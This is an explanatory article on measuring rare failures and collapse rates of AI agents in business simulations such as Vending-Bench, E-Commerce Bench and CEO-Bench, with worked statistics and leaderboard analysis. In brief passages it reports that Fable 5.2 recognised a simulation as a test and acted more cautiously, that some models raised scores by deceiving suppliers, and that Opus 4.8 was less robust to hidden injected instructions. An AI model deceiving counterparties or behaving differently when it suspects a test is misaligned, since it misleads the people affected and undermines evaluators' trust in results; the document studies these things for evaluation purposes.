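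Andon Labs has also let Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each run a radio station for six months. Each model started with the same prompt and $20, then chose the music, managed the finances and looked for sponsors. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes the results as ranging from "competent to unhinged". Each model had only one station, so the differences could come from the models or from chance.

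## What a few runs can reveal about rare failures

Most of the business simulations described so far ran each model three or five times. That is enough to expose an agent that collapses in most runs, but an agent that collapses in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of getting through five runs without a collapse.

### Statistics for bad results

The table compares three invented agents with 100 runs each. Each agent ends 90 runs with $1,200. In the other ten, agent A ends with $500 every time, agent B ends with $500 six times and $0 four times, and agent C ends with $500 nine times and $0 once.

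| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1,130 | $1,110 | $1,125 |
| Standard deviation | $211 | $282 | $231 |
| Worst run | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Collapse rate | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 5th percentile (the fifth-worst run) | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | $500 | $100 | $400 |

The three agents' means differ by less than 2%. The standard deviation is a little more informative, but it would also rise if an agent had a few unusually profitable runs. The worst run is the same for agents B and C, although B collapses four times as often as C. The 5th percentile is the same for all three agents because it doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are.

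A collapse rate or bankruptcy rate counts only the failures that cross a threshold. In *CEO Arena*, 16 of 216 company results were bankruptcies, but 145 companies made a loss.

The average over the worst-scoring fraction of runs, called conditional value at risk, distinguishes all three agents. The measure is well established in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applied it to repeated training runs and to repeated attempts by the same trained agent, and found that the algorithm with the best median was not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) pairs it with the interquartile range, which describes only the middle half of the results.

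This average still mixes how often an agent fails with how badly. Agent C's $400 comes from one total loss and four results of $500, but five results of $400 would give the same figure. The average also needs many runs, because with only five, the worst fifth is a single run and the worst 5% can't be calculated. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so one extra run could change the average a lot.

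Even the standard deviation is uncertain with so few runs. Fan and colleagues give GPT-5.5's standard deviation in E-Commerce Bench as ¥616,000, or ¥689,000 by another common formula, which divides by one less than the number of runs instead of by the number of runs.

### Worst and best runs

The more times an agent repeats a task, the lower its lowest score and the higher its highest score are likely to be. Suppose an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $200.

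| Number of runs | Expected worst run | Expected best run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $831 | $1,169 |
| 5 | $767 | $1,233 |
| 10 | $692 | $1,308 |
| 24 | $610 | $1,390 |

The agent is the same in every row. A model with a worst score of $692 in ten runs may therefore be no less reliable than one with a worst score of $767 in five. To compare them fairly, researchers can take every possible group of five from the ten runs, find the worst score in each group and average those scores. If *n* is the number of runs and *k* is the group size, the *i*-th worst run is the worst in a share of the groups equal to

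C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

With ten runs and groups of five, the worst run gets a weight of 50%, the second worst 28% and the third worst 14%.

Reporting the best run causes the opposite problem. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues select the run that ended with the most cash or, if every run went bankrupt, the one that survived longest. They ran each model three times, so no model benefits from extra attempts, but the rule still favours models whose results vary more. If two models' results are normally distributed with a mean of $1,000 and standard deviations of $100 and $400, their best runs out of three will average about $1,085 and $1,339.

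Like pass@k, the best run's score is a useful measure for someone who can make several attempts and keep one. Chen and colleagues also report what the owner of a real company would need, including the cash history of all three runs and the average survival time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked second, survived an average of 294 of the 500 days.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that an agent collapses with probability *p* in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all avoid a collapse is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the collapse rate:

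(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Five runs without a collapse rule out collapse rates above 45% at 95% confidence. An agent with a higher rate would produce five such runs less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on collapse rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 20% | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% | 86% |
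| 5 | 45% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 60% |
| 24 | 12% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 59 | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An agent that collapses in one run out of five will have no collapses in a set of five runs about a third of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the collapse rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a collapse, and if one of them does collapse, many more runs are needed. When *n* is large and none of the *n* runs collapses, the 95% upper bound on the collapse rate is about 3/*n*.

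The bound is the highest rate that is still plausible after the runs, not an estimate of the rate. It also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 45%, because that claim requires an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, five clean runs give a 95% chance that the rate is below 39%, and an expected rate of 14%. Someone who had good reason to think collapses were rare before the test would get lower figures.

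The usual formula for error bars is unreliable when failures are rare and runs are few. It gives the standard error of a rate as √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. If an agent has no collapses in three runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on tens of thousands of simulated datasets with known success rates. Even with 100 results per dataset, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

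Five runs are too few to estimate a collapse rate precisely with any of these methods. For two collapses in five runs, the usual formula gives a range from −3% to 83%, even though a rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives 12% to 77%. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which gives 5% to 85%, too cautious. The bounds in the table use the one-sided version of this method, so they are also somewhat cautious.

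### Comparing an old model with a new one

Suppose an old model collapsed in two of its five runs and a new one in none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of this split if the two models were equally reliable. The two collapses could have occurred in any of C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of runs, and in C(5, 2) = 10 of those pairs, both runs belong to the old model. The probability is therefore 10/45, or about 22%.

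This one-sided test considers only whether the new model is better. Researchers usually want a probability below 5% before they conclude that a difference is real, so this comparison alone does not establish an improvement. It also does not show that the models are equally reliable. With five runs each, if the new model never collapsed, the old one would have to collapse at least four times to bring the probability below 5% (four collapses give 2.4%). With ten runs each, four collapses against none would be enough (4.3%).

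E-Commerce Bench tested 18 models, which form 153 pairs, so a reader who searches the results for a striking contrast between two models may find one that is due to chance.

Five runs of each model can reveal much more about typical results than about rare failures. If the old and new models were equally good, the chance that all five of the new model's scores would be higher than all five of the old model's is 1 in 252 (C(10, 5) = 252). The same ten runs can therefore provide strong evidence that the new model usually earns more, but almost no evidence that it collapses less often.

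### Runs that share a seed or a market

These calculations treat every run as a separate draw from all the situations an agent might face, but many benchmarks don't work that way. All five runs of each model in E-Commerce Bench used one fixed world, and Chen and colleagues used seed 42 for every run in CEO-Bench. Market research in CEO-Bench therefore always reveals new customer groups in the same order, whatever else the agent does.

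Five clean runs in one world still give a valid bound of 45%, but only for that world. If that world is an easy one, more runs in it will lower the bound without making it any more relevant to other worlds.

CEO Arena produced 24 results for each agent by combining three seeds with eight line-ups of companies. Within a seed, the line-ups share the random events that affect the whole market. Any two of an agent's line-ups also have six of its seven rivals in common. If *ρ* is the correlation between results with the same seed and *m* is the number of results per seed, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent results is

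*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If results that share a seed were uncorrelated, 24 clean results would put an upper bound of 12% on the collapse rate. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, they count as only 24 ÷ 2.4 = 10 independent results, and the bound rises to 26%. If the seed completely determined the outcome, they would count as three, and the bound would be 63%. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary error bars performed badly in small samples even when corrected for this kind of clustering.

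CEO Arena's results show that even an average over 24 outcomes can be uncertain. Qwen 3.8 Max made a mean profit of $8,040, but its average switched between profit and loss when the researchers repeated its eight line-ups with one of the seeds. They report standard deviations and how often results kept the same sign, and note that informative confidence intervals would need many more repeats.

Nor can researchers count each step of a long run as a separate test, because errors within a run tend to cluster.

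### The cost of more runs

Andon Labs says that a Vending-Bench 2 run averages 60 to 100 million output tokens. The usual five runs produce 300 to 500 million, and 299 runs would produce 18 to 30 billion. For comparison, all 60,000 coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens.

Chen and colleagues report that two of their best runs in CEO-Bench, by Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cost $265 and $348. At those prices, 299 runs would cost about $79,000 and $104,000. A large AI company could afford this for an important model, but few academic groups could for 16 models. Reliable agents cost more to test because runs that end early in bankruptcy are cheaper.

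### Pooling different tasks

Evaluators can get more data by combining results from many shorter tasks. Khanal and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 396 tasks in each of two harnesses. The nearly 1,200 runs of a model in one harness can give a fairly precise average failure rate, though three runs provide very little information about any one task.

An average failure rate applies only to the mixture of tasks it was measured on. A 1% failure rate could mean a 1% risk on every task or certain failure on one task in a hundred. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks and their difficulty. Short tasks also cannot reveal failures that take months of simulated time to develop.

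Pooling runs across models has a similar weakness. Ten of the 90 runs in E-Commerce Bench ended in bankruptcy, but all ten came from four of the 18 models, so the overall rate of 11% is a poor estimate for any particular model. The other 14 models had no bankruptcies in 70 runs, which would limit their average bankruptcy rate to about 4%. That limit is too low, because these models were selected for having no bankruptcies.

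### Starting from a difficult moment

Researchers could also save a run when it gets into trouble and restart it many times from that point. Suppose an agent's cash falls below $100 in 20% of full runs, and 10% of the restarts from such moments end in insolvency. If an agent cannot become insolvent without first falling below $100, the overall rate is

0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

Restarts avoid re-simulating the uneventful months before the trouble began. Statisticians call the general method multilevel splitting, and it can use several stages of increasing danger. Each restart needs the complete saved state, including the agent's notes, its recent history and the simulator's data.

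The saved moments also have to come from ordinary runs in their natural proportions. If researchers invent a crisis, they learn how often the agent recovers from it, but not how often it would get into such a crisis on its own. Even with ordinary runs, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the agent reaches the danger point. If one of five full runs reaches it, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.5% to 72%, and more restarts will not narrow it.

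Choosing the danger signal is harder for a loss of coherence than for insolvency. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the ideal signal would be the probability of eventual failure given everything so far. Calculating it would mean considering every possible continuation, and even a small model has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. A practical signal has to rise before a failure occurs, and one based on low cash would not rise for an agent that has stopped working but still has its money.

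### Making rare outputs more common

Importance sampling deliberately makes a failure more likely and then corrects for having done so. Researchers sample outputs from an altered model *q* instead of the original model *p*. If *h*(*x*) is 1 when output *x* is a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

(1/*k*) Σᵢ [*p*(*xᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*)

A failure that the altered model produces 50 times as often as the original counts as only one-fiftieth of a failure.

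In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to study harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

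Yang and colleagues altered the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. In one group of tests, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain repetition for events rarer than one in ten million. Their models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

Neither result transfers easily to a year of simulated business. The correction for a whole text is the product of the corrections for all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. A Vending-Bench 2 run has tens of millions of tokens, so a few samples with enormous weights could determine the estimate. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do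 not have for Claude or GPT models.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that their test was too small to contain. For each query, they measured the probability *p* that the model would produce a particular bad output, even if it had not yet done so. They converted this probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score, *S*(*ψ*), often follows a straight line:

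log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they calculated the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. When they used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test, and they assumed that later queries would be of the same kind.

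Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can be badly wrong. Their forecasts of how likely language models were to begin a reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models they tested. One possible cause is a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million causes a failure, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about 100. The highest scores in the test then come from other kinds of prompt and carry little information about the dangerous kind.

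Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecasts become more accurate. This reduced their squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to protect a password and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid world with rare traps.

These experiments used single prompts or small games. For a year-long simulation, researchers would need a score for how close each run came to collapse, and many more than five runs to fit a line to the highest scores. For insolvency, an obvious score is the run's lowest bank balance. In E-Commerce Bench, 17 of the 90 runs had an overdrawn account on at least one morning, and ten of those went bankrupt. The other seven were near misses that a bankruptcy count leaves out. Researchers would need a different score for loss of coherence.

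## Average and worst runs in the vending simulations

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, kept testing new models on the original Vending-Bench until it retired the benchmark in November 2025. The benchmark's final leaderboard gives both the mean and the lowest score of each model's five runs. Scores are much higher on the successor, Vending-Bench 2, where Andon Labs ranks models by their average score alone.

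### Eight models on the original benchmark

The table lists eight models in order of release, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The last column shows the worst run's net worth divided by the mean, so a model whose five runs all ended with the same net worth would get 1.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Worst ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0.21 |
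| o3 | $1,843 | $569 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | $2,077 | $1,250 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4 | $4,694 | $3,333 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | $3,579 | $2,690 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2,465 | $1,095 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.1 | $2,380 | $1,425 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $4,388 | $3,770 | 0.86 |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro, the mean result roughly doubled, while the worst result rose almost eightfold. If every run had improved in proportion to the mean, Gemini 3 Pro's worst run would have ended with about $940 instead of $3,770, and the ratio of the worst result to the mean would have stayed at 0.21.

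The mean rose by $2,170. The worst of the five runs rose by $3,294, which added a fifth of that amount, $659, to the mean. This was 30% of the increase, more than the one-fifth share expected if all five runs had improved equally. The other 70% came from the remaining four runs, whose average rose from about $2,650 to $4,540.

Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its worst run, which made a profit of $750 while Sonnet's lost $24. Its other four runs averaged about $2,280, less than Sonnet's other four, and its overall mean was 6% lower. Someone who saw only the two means would have concluded that Opus 4 was slightly worse.

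Later models did not always keep these gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out several months after Opus 4 and had a higher mean, but its worst run was lower. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and its average run earned less than GPT-5's worst. The best choice also depends on whether a buyer cares more about the mean or the worst run. Grok 4 has the highest mean, but Gemini 3 Pro's worst run ended $437 higher than Grok 4's.

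The ratio makes weak runs look better than they were, because even an agent that sells nothing keeps most of its $500 starting balance for a while. For example, o3's worst run ended with 31% of the model's mean net worth, but its $69 profit was only 5% of the mean profit. Gemini 3 Pro's worst run made 84% of the model's mean profit, so subtracting the starting balance hardly changes its ratio. Measured by profit, the worst runs improved even more than the table shows.

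### How far the worst scores can be trusted

All 30 runs by the six models from Opus 4 onwards ended with at least twice the starting balance. That is good evidence that failures like Sonnet's $476 run had become less common overall. It is much weaker evidence about any one model, since five runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 45%.

All six models also beat the one human participant's $844 in their worst runs, although that figure comes from a single attempt.

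An agent could stop working well before the end of a run and still get a high final score, because the daily fee is only $2. It could earn $1,500, lose coherence and still finish with most of the money. Some of the differences between models may also come from how many simulated days each completed in its 2,000 messages.

Of the eight models, Gemini 3 Pro came closest to meeting Backlund and Petersson's two conditions for saturation, which are high net worth and low variance between runs. But GPT-5.1, released the same month, had a run that ended 40% below its mean, so the field as a whole had not met the low-variance condition when Andon Labs retired the benchmark.

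### The rules of Vending-Bench 2

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 again start with $500 and pay $2 a day, but they deal with more difficult suppliers and customers. According to Andon Labs' page on the benchmark, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change a deal after the agent has accepted it, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds at any time. Agents also get better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

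A run lasts a full simulated year, which usually takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and this rule is in the agent's instructions. Unsold stock no longer counts, so an agent has to stop buying early enough to sell what it has.

The fixed length makes an early loss of coherence much easier to see in the scores. If an agent stopped working on the first day, its $500 would run out around day 250, and the run would end soon afterwards with almost nothing in the bank. A late loss is still hard to see, because an agent that earned $5,000 in six months and then did nothing would lose only about $365 in fees by the end of the year, plus any refunds.

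### Scores in 2026

Average scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. Futurism reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored just under $5,500. By mid-November 2026, its successor Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese news item about the leaderboard. That is still far below the about $63,000 a year that a strong human strategy could make, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI.

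New models sometimes do worse than their predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives an average of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, which is $1,947 less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 reached only $5,422, though Fable 5.2 later reached $9,628 and twelfth place.

None of these averages shows whether a run collapsed, which a shop owner would want to know. If Gemini 4 Carbon had five runs, its $16,484 average could come from five good runs, or from four that ended with about $20,600 and one that went bankrupt.

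Very low averages are an exception. Grok 4.3 averaged $35. Even if it had six runs, their balances added up to only $210, so unless some balances were negative, no run ended with more than that and every run lost more than half of its starting money. A mean can therefore show that a model nearly always fails, but it can't show that a model which usually succeeds occasionally fails.

### What the error bands rule out

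Andon Labs' leaderboard in late September 2026 also gave a ± figure for each of the top ten models, without defining it. The figure is probably either the standard deviation of the runs or the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Either would limit how bad the worst run can have been.

Suppose that the worst of *n* runs ended *d* dollars below the mean. The other runs must together be *d* dollars above it. The spread is smallest when they share this equally, with each run *d*/(*n* − 1) above the mean, and the standard error is then exactly *d*/(*n* − 1). Any other arrangement makes it larger. Therefore

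worst run ≥ mean − (*n* − 1) × standard error

With five runs, the worst result can be at most four standard errors (about 1.79 standard deviations) below the mean. The table applies both limits, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Model | Average balance | ± | Lowest possible run if ± is the standard deviation | Lowest possible run if ± is the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $13,600 | $11,200 |
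| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $7,400 | $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $8,800 | $6,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $7,200 | $4,300 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $6,200 | $2,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | $6,400 | $4,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | $6,800 | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $5,600 | $2,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $5,100 | $2,100 |
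| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | $6,700 | $5,900 |

These balances are lower bounds, and the worst runs probably ended higher. Even on the less favourable reading, no run by any of the ten models ended below $2,100, so none went bankrupt. According to the leaderboard, each average covers five runs, but according to the September post, some of the same averages cover six. With six runs, the lowest possible balance in the table would be about $700, for Opus 5, which is still more than the agent started with.

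This supports Backlund's remark that current models survive the full year, at least for the best ones. The ten models had the highest averages of the 63 on the leaderboard, and a bankruptcy would have made it harder for a model to rank that high. Models with no bankruptcies on Vending-Bench 2 can still go bankrupt in other simulations. GPT-5.5 did so in two runs of E-Commerce Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol in two runs of CEO-Bench.

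Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. An agent that stopped working late in the year could still finish with a balance of several thousand dollars, but it would use fewer tools or none after it stopped.

The ± figures are mixed on whether results have become more consistent since 2025. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the average doubled and the ± fell from 18% of the average to 7%. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the average rose by 39% and the ± rose from 17% of the average to 19%. With so few runs, both changes could be partly luck.

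If the runs follow a bell curve, the worst of five should on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which allows a rough comparison with the original benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's worst-to-mean ratio would be 0.92 if the ± is a standard deviation and 0.82 if it is a standard error. For Opus 5, the ratios would be 0.78 and 0.51. Gemini 3 Pro's ratio on the original, easier benchmark was 0.86, so Opus 5 was probably less consistent despite being a much newer model. Andon Labs could settle this by publishing the final balance of every run.

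### Individual runs in Andon Labs' reports

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and made mistakes typical of far weaker ones. It often left its machine mostly empty, accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership".

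That agent had started with $500, so it must have taken in at least $8,500 before or while it made these payments. It could evidently run a business, but it lost more on one bad deal than most of the leading models earn in a year. A $9,000 loss lowers a five-run average by only $1,800, which a reader could easily attribute to slightly weaker bargaining. As agents earn more, they can also lose more to a single mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run in the original benchmark lost only $24 because the agent had never earned anything.

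Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tests, including ones where attackers hide instructions in text the model reads. Resisting hidden instructions differs from recognising a dishonest supplier, but both require an agent to distrust what it is told. Anthropic says its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Those safeguards probably would not block a simulated supplier's sales pitch, though.

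The result surprised Andon Labs, so it repeated the test with less reasoning. Opus 4.8 did much better on the "High" setting than on "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Its low average was therefore partly due to the evaluators' choice of reasoning setting.

Claude Fable 5 seems to have been more uniformly weak. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs describes the model's runs as clustering in roughly one band, well below Opus 4.7, at every level of reasoning. This resembles the steady but weak agent more than the good agent with one collapse, so removing rare disasters would do little to raise the model's average.

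Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test. According to 新智元's account of a post by Andon Labs, the model recalled parts of the simulator's sales formula from the original paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as part of the test. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than it needed to. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution and also mentions weak bargaining and poor memory.

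Caution like this could lower an agent's average but improve its worst run, because small orders limit how much a dishonest supplier can take. If so, Fable 5.2 may be safer than its twelfth place suggests, but the published average is not enough to confirm this. The model might also be less careful in a real shop, where it would have no reason to suspect a test. Other models raised their scores by deceiving suppliers, so a high balance does not measure good management alone.

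### Real shops

Andon Labs has also tested agents in real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, each run by one or more agents. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers can ask them for special orders on Slack, a workplace chat service. For a fee, Andon Labs' staff help with ordering and physical jobs such as restocking.

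The best known of these businesses is Project Vend, a collaboration with Anthropic. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first of its two phases, the agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop did not make a profit. The agent's mistakes added up, and customers exploited its willingness to give discounts.

The agent kept working while its losses from small discounts accumulated, which matches neither of the two kinds of collapse seen in the simulations. The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed this weakness, because it used a formula to simulate how customers responded to prices, and no customer ever asked for a discount. Vending-Bench 2 comes closer because it includes refund demands, but a high score there is still weak evidence that an agent can refuse a friendly colleague who asks for a discount every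 day.

The business did better in the second phase, but by then Anthropic and Andon Labs had switched to a newer model, rewritten the instructions, added tools and created new roles, including the second agent that acted as chief executive. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

Separating the effects of two changes, such as a new model and new tools, would take four versions of the shop, one for each combination of old and new. Separating the effects of all four changes would take 16 versions, or 80 runs if each version were run five times. That is feasible in a simulation but hardly in an office, where customers also learn from one run to the next which requests the agent will grant.

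Even without the other changes, comparing the two phases would only compare one run with another. The first phase might have been an unlucky run of the old model and the second a lucky run of the new one. Project Vend is useful for discovering kinds of failure that a simulation lacks, but it cannot show whether the worst runs are better with newer models.

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer Andon Labs experiment that began in December 2026, includes many more businesses. AI models invent businesses, run them with real customers and compete to earn the most. Eight of the first businesses, including a shop for funeral programmes and a translation service, had made 11 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these early losses do not count as collapses, but they do show a wide gap between making a profit in a simulated year and running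 a profitable real business.

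## Bankruptcy rates in newer business simulations

Andon Labs' leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2 gives no bankruptcy counts, but counts are available for three other simulations from 2026. Ten of 90 runs went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench, 25 of 48 in CEO-Bench and 16 of 216 in CEO Arena. These totals are hard to compare because each comes from a different set of models. However, the 11 models tested in both E-Commerce Bench and CEO-Bench went bankrupt in 2 of 60 runs in the first and 15 of 33 in the second.

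### Eighteen models in one online market

In E-Commerce Bench, an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It chooses among 12 types of shop and buys stock from 576 suppliers, of whom 152 are fraudulent. Most actions take time from a ten-hour working day. For example, checking the bank balance takes ten simulated minutes and messaging suppliers takes 30. The score is the money the agent has at the end, excluding the value of unsold stock.

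Fan and colleagues used the same world and fixed rules in every run, so two agents that took the same actions would end the year with the same amount of money. The spread in the results therefore comes almost entirely from the agents' actions. YC-Bench, another 2026 simulation, also follows fixed rules, but its agents run a startup for about 500 steps and do not negotiate with suppliers.

The table shows ten of the 18 models. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes spreads comparable between models that earn very different amounts.

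| Model | Mean final assets | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 0.22 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 0.23 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 0.98 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 0.46 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.43 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | 1.03 | 2 of 5 |
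| Qwen3.7-Max | ¥165,000 | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | 0.20 | 0 of 5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 earned almost exactly the same on average, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt twice and Opus 4.7 never did.

A model can have a low ratio whether it consistently makes or loses money. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 multiplied their starting money by about 14 and 8 on average, with little spread between runs. Kimi K2.6 was just as consistent, but it lost 30% of its starting money on average, and the spread was too small for any of its five runs to have broken even.

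A high ratio can also result either from bankruptcies or from a wide spread among runs that survive. GPT-5.5's three surviving runs averaged about ¥1.18 million, more than any model except GPT-5.6 Sol, while its other two lost everything. Qwen3.7-Max never went bankrupt but had nearly as high a ratio, with results from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. The ¥6,290 run lost 94% of its starting money, a collapse that the bankruptcy count leaves out.

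The other four bankruptcies all occurred in Qwen3.5-Plus's five runs. Its mean of ¥1,100 is so close to zero that the ratio would be meaningless.

### Running out of cash before the first sale

An agent in E-Commerce Bench can go bankrupt even if it makes a profit on everything it sells, because it pays for stock immediately but waits weeks for the proceeds. It has to receive the goods, sell them and ship them before the nine-day escrow period begins. In one example from Fan and colleagues, an order of 40 accessories cost ¥2,447 and brought in its first cash on day 16.

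Suppose an agent starts with cash *B*, spends *S* on stock, pays *c* a day to run its shops and receives its first revenue after *T* days. If it has no other costs, it stays out of debt as long as

*S* ≤ *B* − *cT*

Four shops cost ¥460 a day in total, so the agent needs to keep ¥7,360, or about 7% of its starting cash, to cover a 16-day wait. Shipping and storage add to this.

One of the two bankrupt GPT-5.5 runs kept far less, spending more than 99% of its money in three days. On the afternoon of 3 January, it received a warning that its balance no longer covered the ¥460 daily cost of its shops.

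Neither run sold anything, and both ended on day 17 with debts of about ¥10,500. Both agents had probably closed their shops by the end of the first week, perhaps to save money. After that week, the simulation charges ¥1,000 a day for having no open shop, and ten days of that charge would account for nearly all of each debt. If its shop had stayed open, the run that received the warning would have been overdrawn the next morning and bankrupt several days before day 17. Reopening a shop costs ¥500, more than the agent had left on 3 January.

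A Qwen3.5-Plus run failed much more slowly. The agent opened four shops on the first day and spent about three-fifths of its money on stock in January, but the stock hardly sold. Storage charges rise with the age of the goods, and its daily bill grew from ¥74 in late January to ¥426 in May. Half of its 24 orders went to fraudulent suppliers. It became overdrawn on 2 May and sold off the stock of three shops one day before the ten-day limit, but the sale raised too little to avoid bankruptcy.

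Some overdrafts were oversights. Across all 90 runs, agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings, they could have covered the debt by withdrawing revenue that was already available, which takes only ten simulated minutes. No tool shows how many mornings in a row an agent has been overdrawn, so agents have to keep count themselves.

### A software company that cannot go into debt

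CEO-Bench is a less forgiving simulation in which the agent runs a software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. The simulation ends as soon as the company's cash falls below zero. The agent can write Python programs that use 34 tools and a database with 19 tables. The company pays immediately for advertising, development and computing capacity, but customers pay by subscription and research projects take weeks to improve the product. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, so a company that stops improving its product loses subscribers.

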